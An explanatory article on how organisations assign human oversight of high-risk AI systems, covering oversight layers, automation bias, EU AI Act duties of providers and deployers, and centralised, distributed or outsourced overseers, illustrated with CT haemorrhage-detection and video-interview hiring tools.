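# Centralised, distributed and outsourced human oversight of AI systems

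## What human oversight involves and who takes part

Human oversight of an AI system is the deliberately assigned work of monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. Hospitals, lenders, employers and public authorities use AI systems whose mistakes can injure people or deprive them of a job, a loan or a benefit. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. An organisation providing oversight has to decide which people will monitor the system, which of them may stop it, where to place them, and whether to employ them or pay another company to do the work.

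### A tool that looks for bleeding in the brain

Some hospitals use AI software that searches CT scans of the head for haemorrhage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tool as a worked example. The tool analyses each scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. It may also move the scan up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the images with the tool's marks available, then writes and signs the report that other doctors act on.

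The radiologist uses the tool and is also the first person to oversee it. On any scan, the radiologist may ignore the tool's output, correct it or stop displaying it. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, meaning a change in the tool's performance over time as patients, scanners or software change. Suspending the tool requires wider authority. In the example, the Clinical Lead suspends it for the kinds of case where it has gone wrong, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. The hospital is imaginary, so the example shows how these duties could fit together but not how well they would work.

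Real tools of this kind need monitoring. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, taken in late 2022. The best product detected bleeding in 90.3% of the 176 patients who had it, and the worst in 61.4%. All three raised false alarms, often on normal anatomy. Radiologists also miss bleeds. At least one product detected eight that two radiologists, reading one after the other, had both missed.

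Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, found a similar pattern in 67 Moscow hospitals. Among 1,101 scans with bleeding, the AI services missed 45 and the radiologists missed 12, with no scan missed by both. The experts who set the reference answers could see both the radiologists' reports and the AI results, which may partly explain why they found no bleed that both had missed. Correct AI results still did not prevent the radiologists' 12 misses. The radiologists had access to those results, so they either did not look at them or looked and disagreed.

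### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation names the overseers, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. One or more people then monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law requires it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses a similar definition in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, because a person can then still stop an output before it takes effect.

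According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), overseers may work alone or as a team, and may stop the system and call in others, such as developers who can alter it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that most overseers are either domain experts, such as a radiologist, who can judge whether an output is right, or oversight experts trained to spot AI failures.

A person with no power to change anything meets neither definition, whatever their job title. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but EDPS points out that the group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

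Oversight also differs from controlling a system directly, although authors draw the line in different places. For example, someone who watches an automated car and can order it to stop is overseeing it, while a driver at the wheel is controlling it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" only for operational measures that act before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for policy and governance or for review after the event. It builds on management research, which defines control as the ability to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself. By Manheim and Homewood's definitions, a radiologist who overrides a false alarm before signing the report is controlling the system, and a senior radiologist who audits that report a month later is overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues, however, call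 both radiologists overseers.

The distinction between oversight and control is hard to maintain even within Manheim and Homewood's own scheme, which includes an "active" form of oversight where a person monitors in real time and steps in. Their example is an automated factory line with a human quality inspector. A manager can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as one part of a single system that controls its own output. The choice of description can affect how the firm manages the work, even though the work itself is the same. The broad usage, which counts both roles as oversight, is more practical for anyone assigning staff, since the same radiologist may correct one scan and later report a pattern of errors. But it can hide the fact that watching prevents nothing unless someone can also act, which Manheim and Homewood's distinction makes clear.

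### Four steps, repeated

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. These tasks would apply if, for example, an AI tool marked a patient's harmless calcification as a bleed.

1. **Monitor.** The radiologist compares the mark with the images, earlier scans and the clinical notes, and sees that it is wrong.
2. **Assess risk.** A false bleed in the report could lead to treatment the patient does not need, so the radiologist judges the error a danger to the patient.
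3. **Decide.** The radiologist chooses to override the tool.
4. **Intervene.** The radiologist changes the report that the tool has drafted.

The same steps apply to a run of such errors, but different people take them. The clinical safety officer sees false alarms rising on a dashboard and works out how many patients they could affect. A radiology governance committee decides to limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the Clinical Lead suspends it. Then monitoring starts again so the overseers can see whether the change helped.

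Monitoring fails if the right information does not reach the overseer, or if the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervention fails if the overseer lacks the authority or skill to act, or if no action is feasible in the time available. When a radiologist finds a fault that no single correction will fix, the remaining option is to escalate by passing the warning to someone with more authority or different expertise.

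### Three layers

Escalation works only if someone is ready to receive the warning. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, and each layer goes through the four steps at its own pace.

| Layer | Who oversees the CT tool | What they examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The tool's output for one patient, during the reading | Ignore or override the output; seek a second opinion; escalate urgent findings |
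| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after incidents | Restrict or suspend the tool; order retraining or a redesign; change local procedures |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports and negligence claims | Require retraining; restrict use; impose sanctions; withdraw certification |

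Gaube and colleagues describe the timing of the compliance layer in two ways. Their general description calls it real-time monitoring, but in the CT case the compliance staff carry out periodic audits and respond to serious incidents. The CT version is easier to picture, since regulators are not present while radiologists work.

Some faults don't show up in any single case. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group where a central team monitors 17 radiology algorithms developed in-house. Weekly runs of one, a brain-imaging algorithm, dropped to zero. The team asked the scanner technologists and learned that the description attached to the images had changed, so the routing software no longer sent them to the algorithm. A radiologist reading one scan would at most have noticed a missing result. Mayo put its first algorithm into full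 use in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024.

### Automation bias

In real-time oversight, people see the machine's answer while forming their own. This can expose them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which human-factors researchers first described in aviation. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell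 less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated, and the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital.

Radiologists who use a real tool for detecting brain bleeds describe themselves quite differently. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 of them in a US practice that reads scans remotely. Only 3.1% said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, and 6.2% admitted to checking less thoroughly after it reported no bleed. A survey cannot show how carefully people check. But the mammogram readers began by seeing their tool give ten right answers in a row, whereas fewer than one in five of the surveyed radiologists thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. People probably check a tool less when it is nearly always right than when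 it often raises false alarms. If so, the errors that better tools still make could be harder to catch.

Automation bias can also make a decision effectively automated even when a human formally makes it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced an algorithm that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decisions but, according to EDPS, frequently followed the rating. EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to oversee that system as if it made the decisions alone.

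### Providers, deployers and the people who work for them

In the CT example, the vendor is what the AI Act calls a provider and the hospital is a deployer, and the law gives them different duties. In the wording that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A user is a person who works with the system's output, and an overseer is a person whose assigned job includes watching the system and stepping in. An outside supplier is a company that does some of this work under contract.

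One person or organisation can hold several of these roles. The radiologist is both user and overseer. In another of Gaube and colleagues' cases, so is a person with type 1 diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump. The wearer relies on the pump, checks its dosing against physical symptoms and may switch the automation off. Mayo Clinic is both provider and deployer of the algorithms it builds.

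Elsewhere, the roles are spread across several organisations. Hospitals in the United Kingdom send urgent head scans to Medica, a teleradiology company whose radiologists read them with the help of a bleed detector from the developer Qure.ai. Qure.ai is the provider. Medica is an outside supplier to the hospitals, but it also fits the definition of a deployer because it runs the tool within its own workflow. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes how Medica checks the results. Thirty auditing radiologists re-examined a random sample of 1,315 patients' scans from 44 hospitals, and none reviewed their own reports. All the authors worked for Medica or Qure.ai, so the paper is better evidence of how a supplier can organise a second review than of how well the tool performs. A hospital that buys readings this way may also come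 to depend on an AI tool it did not choose. Gaube and colleagues note that an outside company covering nights may use a different tool from the hospital's own.

### Where overseers sit and who employs them

Human oversight arrangements differ in where the overseers sit and who employs them. Under centralised oversight, one team covers many systems, sites or uses. Distributed oversight spreads the tasks over several people, units or organisations, usually close to each use. In a mixed model, a central team sets rules and monitors the whole while local overseers handle individual cases. Whichever model is used, the overseers may work for the deployer, the provider or an outside supplier. Medica's auditors, for example, are both centralised and external.

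The answers to the two questions can be combined in any way, as the table shows for the CT tool. Mayo and Medica are real organisations, but the examples in the other cells are invented.

| | Deployer's staff | Provider's staff | Outside supplier's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central** | A hospital group's safety team watches the tool at every site | The vendor's engineers watch the tool across all client hospitals | One company audits readings for many hospitals, as Medica does |
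| **Distributed** | Each hospital's radiologists check the tool on their own patients | The vendor places a specialist in each hospital | An agency sends radiologists to work in each hospital |
| **Mixed** | Radiologists judge single outputs and a central team tracks patterns, as at Mayo | The vendor's specialists on site handle faults and its head office tracks drift | A contractor staffs the reading rooms and runs a central monitoring desk |

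A hospital group that moves its safety officers from each site to head office has centralised their work without outsourcing it. If the group hires agency radiologists to work in the existing reading rooms at each site, it has outsourced the work but kept it distributed. One arrangement can also fall into several categories, as when a hospital's own radiologists check every scan and the vendor's engineers monitor the system for drift.

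## What providers and deployers each owe

The EU's AI Act lets deployers organise their own resources, so a hospital may keep checks with the radiologists at each site or move them to a central team. The section on outsourcing discusses whether that freedom covers overseers from an outside company. The Act does specify which duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system and which on the deployer. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI for robot-assisted surgery as examples.

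### How the Act divides the work

Article 14, which Spain's AI supervision agency reprints in a guide for companies (AESIA, 2025), requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the CT example, a control that hides the tool's marks would be a built-in measure, while an instruction that a radiologist must read the images before signing the report would be a measure for the hospital to carry out. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

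The system must also reach the deployer in a form that lets overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt

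An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The table shows them alongside the provider's duties, including those that apply after sale under Articles 20, 72 and 73.

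| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Design the system for oversight; tell the deployer which measures to carry out | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; tell workers if the system will be used on them |
| During use | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs for its customers | Follow the instructions; monitor the system; check any input data it controls; keep logs for at least six months; tell people when the system helps make decisions about them |
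| When something goes wrong | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system; tell deployers; report serious incidents to the authorities | Suspend use if the system may present a risk; tell the provider and the authorities |

A weakness of the choice Article 14 gives providers is that they could build in very little and write in the instructions that a qualified person must review every output, leaving the deployer to supply the staff time. The Act limits this, since the system itself must still be fit for oversight and the measures must match the risk, but it does not specify how much work a provider may pass on. A buyer should therefore estimate the staff time the oversight instructions require before signing the contract. If a CV-sorting tool rejects 400 applicants a week and the instructions require a three-minute review of each, the employer needs 20 hours of a recruiter's time a week.

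AESIA expects more of deployers than Article 26 requires. Under its guide, the deployer runs acceptance tests before adopting the system and ensures that it complies with the Act in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system according to them. The guide is not binding, and a small employer could hardly verify every technical requirement that the Act places on a vendor. The acceptance test is still good advice because it is the deployer's last chance to find out that a tool works badly on its own patients or applicants before anyone relies on it.

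According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), deployers may also become providers if they put their own name on a high-risk system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that retrains a bought CT tool on its own scans should check whether it has become a provider. If it has, it takes on the provider's duties for that version. The original vendor must then give the hospital technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly specified that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one.

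### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26 lists these four qualities but does not define them. The five abilities in Article 14 are the best available guide to what the qualities mean for a particular job.

Competence means knowing enough about both the work and the system to recognise a wrong output. A recruiter who oversees a CV-sorting tool has to know what a good candidate looks like and which good candidates the tool tends to rank badly, perhaps those with career breaks. Skill in the work alone is not enough, as the mammogram experiment described earlier showed when wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of very experienced radiologists.

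AESIA recommends teaching staff how the system was designed to meet the Act, how to use the monitoring screens and how the organisation's own oversight procedures work, then assessing whether they have learned it. It also suggests a "forced error" mode that produces wrong answers to test whether staff notice. This training is much more specific than general AI literacy, a separate duty that the EU relaxed in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU did not relax Article 26 in the same way, so an employer that puts everyone through the same online course may satisfy the literacy rule and still have overseers who lack the training they need.

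Authority covers the power to reject a single output and the power to stop the system, which different people may hold. The radiologist or recruiter needs to be able to reject an output without asking permission. To check who can stop the system, a deployer can ask who could switch it off at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. If only a manager who is asleep may do so, the night staff cannot do much when they see the system fail.

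Support includes time, usable screens, someone to call, and backing from management. The recruiter who has one afternoon to review 20 hours' worth of applications lacks support, however good the training was. Backing matters because people who override a system can be blamed if they are wrong. If managers question every mistaken override but never question staff for accepting a mistaken output, staff will learn to accept the system's outputs.

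### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The original Act had them apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the two articles.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
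|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, where the product needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market before the relevant date | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |

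A CT tool that needs an outside assessment as a medical device falls in the second row.

The exemption in the last row could cover much software for years. The cut-off applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sold the first copy before the relevant date, a private hospital can buy the same unchanged model afterwards without either of them taking on the new high-risk duties. A buyer should therefore ask when that model first went on sale and what has changed since. For software that the vendor updates every few weeks, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. The Commission's draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the amended Act ties the cut-off to the new dates.

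The European Union also changed the Act so that the Commission can limit some of its requirements, including those in Article 14, where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission cannot limit Article 26. Device law may therefore replace part of a medical device company's oversight duty, but the hospital using the device still has to assign overseers under the AI Act.

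The amending regulation moves machinery into a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission must carry over Article 14 but not Article 26, so a factory could have a machine designed for human oversight but no duty under the AI Act to assign someone competent to oversee it. Workplace safety law may fill that gap.

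### Draft guidelines and missing standards

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve everything the system produces. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider intends for it, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. A CV-sorting tool therefore remains high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every rejection. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense to exempt a system for having it.

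Human involvement can still count as evidence for a narrow exception. A provider may exempt a system that only performs a small procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work a person has already finished, provided the system does not profile people. Software that corrects the grammar of an interview report might qualify, partly because the recruiter has already written the report. The provider has to show that the task is that limited, and adding a reviewer to the process is not enough to show this.

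This is the right approach because human review can easily become a formality. If a reviewer's signature were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, the organisations with the weakest review would benefit most from the exemption.

The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a 2 February deadline (IAPP, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026), and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) says adoption is scheduled for the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no formal timetable. The Commission must also produce separate guidelines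 on applying Articles 14 and 26. Those will matter more to anyone designing an oversight arrangement, because this draft covers only which systems are high-risk.

Technical standards are also late. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. In December 2025, AESIA listed prEN 18229-1, the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, as under development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and all the others as still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for human oversight in October 2026.

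ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international standards project, offers guidance on human oversight of AI systems. An organisation could use it to write procedures, but in October 2026 it was not a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it gave no presumption of compliance. Even prEN 18229-1 would help deployers only indirectly, because the presumption applies to the AI system. A hospital that buys a conforming CT tool will still have to find, train and support its own overseers.

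### What each side has that the other lacks

Some of what oversight needs can come only from the deployer:

- Time. The provider can estimate how long a review takes, but only the employer can take other work off the reviewer's desk.
- Local knowledge. Staff know that one scanner produces noisy images, or that a local college describes its qualifications in an unusual way.
- The power to stop. Even where a provider can switch a system off remotely, the deployer has to decide what staff will do without it.
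- Outcomes. The hospital learns whether a patient really had a bleed, and the lender whether a borrower repaid.
- Protection for people who override. Only their employer can promise that a reasonable override will not count against them.

The provider can compare complaints from many customers and find a fault that looks like a one-off to each of them. It also knows when it has changed the model, the threshold for raising an alert or the surrounding software, whereas a deployer may notice only that the results look different.

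Contracts often need to settle what the Act leaves open. If a vendor hosts a credit-scoring model and updates it overnight, the lender's earlier tests describe a model it no longer uses. The lender should ask for notice before each change and a version number in every log entry, so that it can compare results before and after. It also needs to know who holds the logs, because Article 26 requires a deployer to keep only those under its control. The retention period must be at least six months and must suit the system's purpose. A borrower may default two years after the decision, and a lender that deleted its logs at six months could not then compare the score with the outcome.

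### Following one fault report to the provider and back

To see how the Act's duties connect, suppose that they already apply and that the CT tool from the previous section starts marking harmless calcifications as bleeds after an update to two scanners.

1. A radiologist overrides a false mark and presses a button to report it. The button saves the output, the correction, the scanner and the software version, so the radiologist adds only a short comment.
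2. The clinical safety officer finds eleven similar reports from the same two scanners, all since the update. The officer checks the logs for calcifications that other radiologists may have accepted as bleeds.
3. The hospital decides how serious the fault is. If using the tool as instructed may put patients at risk in the sense the Act defines, the hospital must suspend it and tell the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. If a serious incident has already occurred, the hospital must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For a lesser fault, it informs the provider where relevant.
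4. The provider searches reports from other customers and finds the same pattern at four hospitals with that scanner software. It works out the cause. If the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.
5. The provider warns every affected hospital, including those that have not complained. A useful warning names the scanner software and the tool version, describes the error and says what to do until a fix arrives.
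6. The hospital tests the corrected version on its own stored scans before switching the tool back on. The safety officer tells the radiologists what was wrong and that their reports led to the fix.

The chain is most likely to fail at the first step. Correcting a report takes a radiologist seconds, but filling in a fault form takes minutes, so many small errors will go unreported. The provider may then take silence as a sign that the tool works well. Recording overrides automatically takes no extra effort from the radiologist and lets the safety officer count them, but it does not show who was right, so someone still has to check a sample against the final diagnosis.

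Deployers can easily neglect the last step, because Article 26 does not require them to tell the person who reported a fault how it was handled. Staff who never hear back have less reason to report the next fault.

How a deployer's data should reach the provider is also fairly open. The European Union dropped a planned compulsory template for providers' post-sale monitoring plans, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Until then, hospitals and vendors that want comparable fault reports will have to agree on a format themselves.

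### Whether deployers do their part

The European duties do not yet apply, so nobody can measure compliance with them. The best large-scale evidence on what deployers do comes from US hospitals, and it covers testing and monitoring more than the assignment of overseers.

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota School of Public Health and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate which inpatients were likely to deteriorate, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Of the hospitals using models, 79% obtained them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. On data from their own health system, 61% had tested models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups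 of patients.

Local testing for bias was probably more common than press reports suggested when they took this to mean that more than half of the hospitals did none. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the same survey for the US health department and separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some.

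| Hospitals using predictive AI that reported | 2023: all or most models | 2023: some or few | 2024: all or most models | 2024: some or few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| Testing for bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after installation | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% |

The 2023 figures for "all or most" are so close to those of Nong and colleagues that both analyses probably count the same thing. If so, a further 29% of hospitals had tested at least some of their models for bias.

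The AI Act would require deployers to monitor every high-risk system they use, but the table shows that only 58% of the US hospitals reported evaluating or monitoring all or most of their models after putting them into use. The comparison is rough, because some of these models schedule appointments or simplify billing and might not be high-risk under the Act. But 92% of the hospitals used models to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses, where an undetected fault could do serious harm.

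In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested models for accuracy, 21% whether it tested them for bias and 18% whether it monitored them after installation. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. Clinical departments may have been running tests that this person did not know about. Even so, a hospital will have trouble acting on a warning about a model if its chief information officer does not know whether anyone monitors its models.

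Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals named more than one body accountable for evaluation, and about a quarter named four. Dedicated AI committees were the most common, at 66%, followed by department heads at 60%. Several bodies can bring different kinds of knowledge to a model, but the survey did not cover which of them could switch it off.

All of this is self-reported. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that replied and those that did not, but weighting cannot show whether a reported test was any good. One hospital may have compared thousands of predictions with patients' outcomes while another only looked at a vendor's dashboard, and both could have given the same answer. Both analyses also leave out generative AI, which has since overtaken predictive AI, according to *Generative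 AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

### What a small deployer can do

Money and staff seem to affect whether hospitals test their predictive AI models locally. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Small hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, Chang and colleagues found that 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a system.

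Article 26 makes no exception for small deployers, so a clinic with one IT manager that uses a high-risk tool has the same list of duties as a university hospital. The amending regulation helps smaller firms, for example with simpler technical documentation and lighter quality management, but those two reliefs are for providers.

Part of the difficulty is that a small hospital, however diligent, sees too few bleeds to detect a decline in the tool's performance quickly from its own missed cases. If bleeds were as common as in the Stockholm comparison described earlier, a hospital that performs 1,000 head scans a year would see about 45. A tool that detects 90% of them would miss four or five, and one that had deteriorated to 80% would miss nine. Over three months, the hospital would be comparing about one missed bleed with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

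Other faults show up in much smaller samples, because every scan provides evidence of them, not only scans with a bleed. If the tool normally marks 10% of scans and starts marking 20%, the hospital will see 50 alerts in three months instead of 25. If results stop arriving, it can notice within a day. A small deployer can therefore count outputs, alerts and overrides each week, and rely on the provider or a group of hospitals to estimate how often the tool misses disease. It should get a written promise from the provider to supply those estimates, preferably with separate figures for the kind of equipment it uses.

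A smaller hospital can also do a modest test before buying a tool. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes how UW Health, a US health system, checks predictive models, including those from outside vendors, on its own data and has clinicians review the results. Its measures include the alarm rate and the number of patients staff must investigate to find one true case. The smaller hospital could run the tool on a few hundred past cases with known answers. This could reveal that the tool fails on the local scanners or raises too many alarms, though it would not measure rare errors precisely.

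UW Health's committee also limits its workload. It does not necessarily oversee AI in an approved medical device if the health system cannot modify the model and others have already measured its performance well. This is a sensible way to save work on the initial test, but a riskier reason not to monitor the device afterwards. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* points out that performance depends heavily on the data a model learned from and may degrade for particular patients. Weekly counts take little enough work that the health system could keep them up for approved devices too.

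A small deployer can name one overseer and a deputy with the power to stop the system, write down how staff will work without it, and use fewer systems. A small deployer that cannot spare anyone to look at the weekly figures should not deploy a high-risk system.

### Rules outside the European Union

The US rules for federal agencies' own use of AI are in one respect stricter on deployers than Article 26. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and arrange suitable human oversight. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief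 AI officer grants a waiver.

Article 26 contains no explicit duty to test a system locally before use, so the American rule comes closer to what Nong and colleagues looked for in hospitals. But the American rule applies much more narrowly, because the memorandum binds federal agencies, which can influence their suppliers through contracts, while the AI Act places duties directly on private vendors and deployers. Agencies can also use the waiver, and Article 26 offers no equivalent.

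Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It applies to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions such as searching records, sending messages and making payments. The framework advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide in advance when a person must approve an action. It also covers technical testing and the information and training that users need.

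Approval points suit agents better than a general power to override, since a person who reviews a payment after the agent has sent it may not be able to get the money back. Article 14 is broad enough to allow approval points, because its measures must match the system's autonomy, but it does not specify where providers should put them. The EU's advantage is that its rules will be compulsory for any agent with a high-risk purpose. Splitting the work among several agents would not avoid the rules, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one high-risk system, even if some would be exempt on their own.

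## Assigning each oversight task to a person

Once a deployer has chosen its overseers, it still has to divide the work among them. Three well-trained people can still leave a task undone if each expects one of the others to do it. To guard against this, a deployer can break oversight into separate tasks and write down five things for each:

- the owner, meaning one named person or whoever holds a particular post on that shift
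- a deputy, who takes over when the owner is away
- the trigger, an event or figure that obliges the owner to act
- the time limit for acting
- the power to act, meaning what the owner may do without asking anyone

### A template and a hiring example

Gaube and colleagues developed a template for this kind of planning. The user first describes the task, the AI system, the people involved and the organisation. For each layer of oversight, the user then records the overseers' task, tools, skills, authority and responsibilities, and how they will monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The template has places for decision thresholds and escalation procedures but not for a deputy or a deadline, so a deployer should add both.

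In one of their worked examples, a company assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. One module transcribes the answers. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, and these are worse when the applicant's first language is not English. A good candidate with a cheap microphone and a strong accent may therefore get a low score.

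Three people oversee the system. The hiring manager, who decides whom to invite to an in-person interview, checks the audio and transcript for each applicant and may ignore the score. A technician monitors scores across groups of applicants and may stop the scoring module. A compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment and may also stop the module.

Filling in the template revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two designated overseers, where each might do less because the other shares the duty. Gaube and colleagues do not name the two, but the technician and the compliance officer fit best, since both are allowed to stop the module and neither has a threshold at which they must. For example, if the scores of non-native speakers fell for two weeks, the technician might warn the compliance officer and wait for a ruling on fairness. The compliance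 officer might assume that the technician would have stopped the module if the problem were serious, and the company would keep using the scores in the meantime.

The reporting rules in the example would not prevent this. All three overseers use their own discretion and document problems by reporting them to one another, so a warning can reach all three without anyone recording a decision. Nobody is assigned to go back to applicants whom the company has already rejected because of faulty scores.

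The table shows how the company could close these gaps. The thresholds and deadlines are invented, and a real employer would need to set its own.

| Task | Owner | Deputy | Trigger | Time limit | What the owner may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check one applicant's score | Hiring manager for the vacancy | Another trained hiring manager | An audio warning, or errors in more than 10% of the transcript | Before a rejection goes out | Ignore the score and assess the recording |
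| Stop the module | Technician on duty | Second technician | Average score of any language group falls 10 points in a week | Four working hours | Stop all scoring |
| Decide whether scoring may restart | Compliance officer | Company lawyer | The technician stops the module | Five working days | Refuse a restart or attach conditions |
| Reassess earlier applicants | Head of recruitment | Senior hiring manager | The compliance officer confirms that scores were faulty | Ten working days | Reopen applications and contact applicants |

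The compliance officer can keep the power to stop the module. Several people may safely hold that power as long as one of them has a duty to use it when the trigger occurs. Similarly, in air traffic control, another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, controllers and their supervisors may both disable a malfunctioning system, and unclear responsibilities between them are one of the listed risks.

If restarting the system is a separate decision, the technician can stop it based on a number without first proving discrimination. An unnecessary stop delays some hiring, but an unjustified restart could deny more applicants a fair chance.

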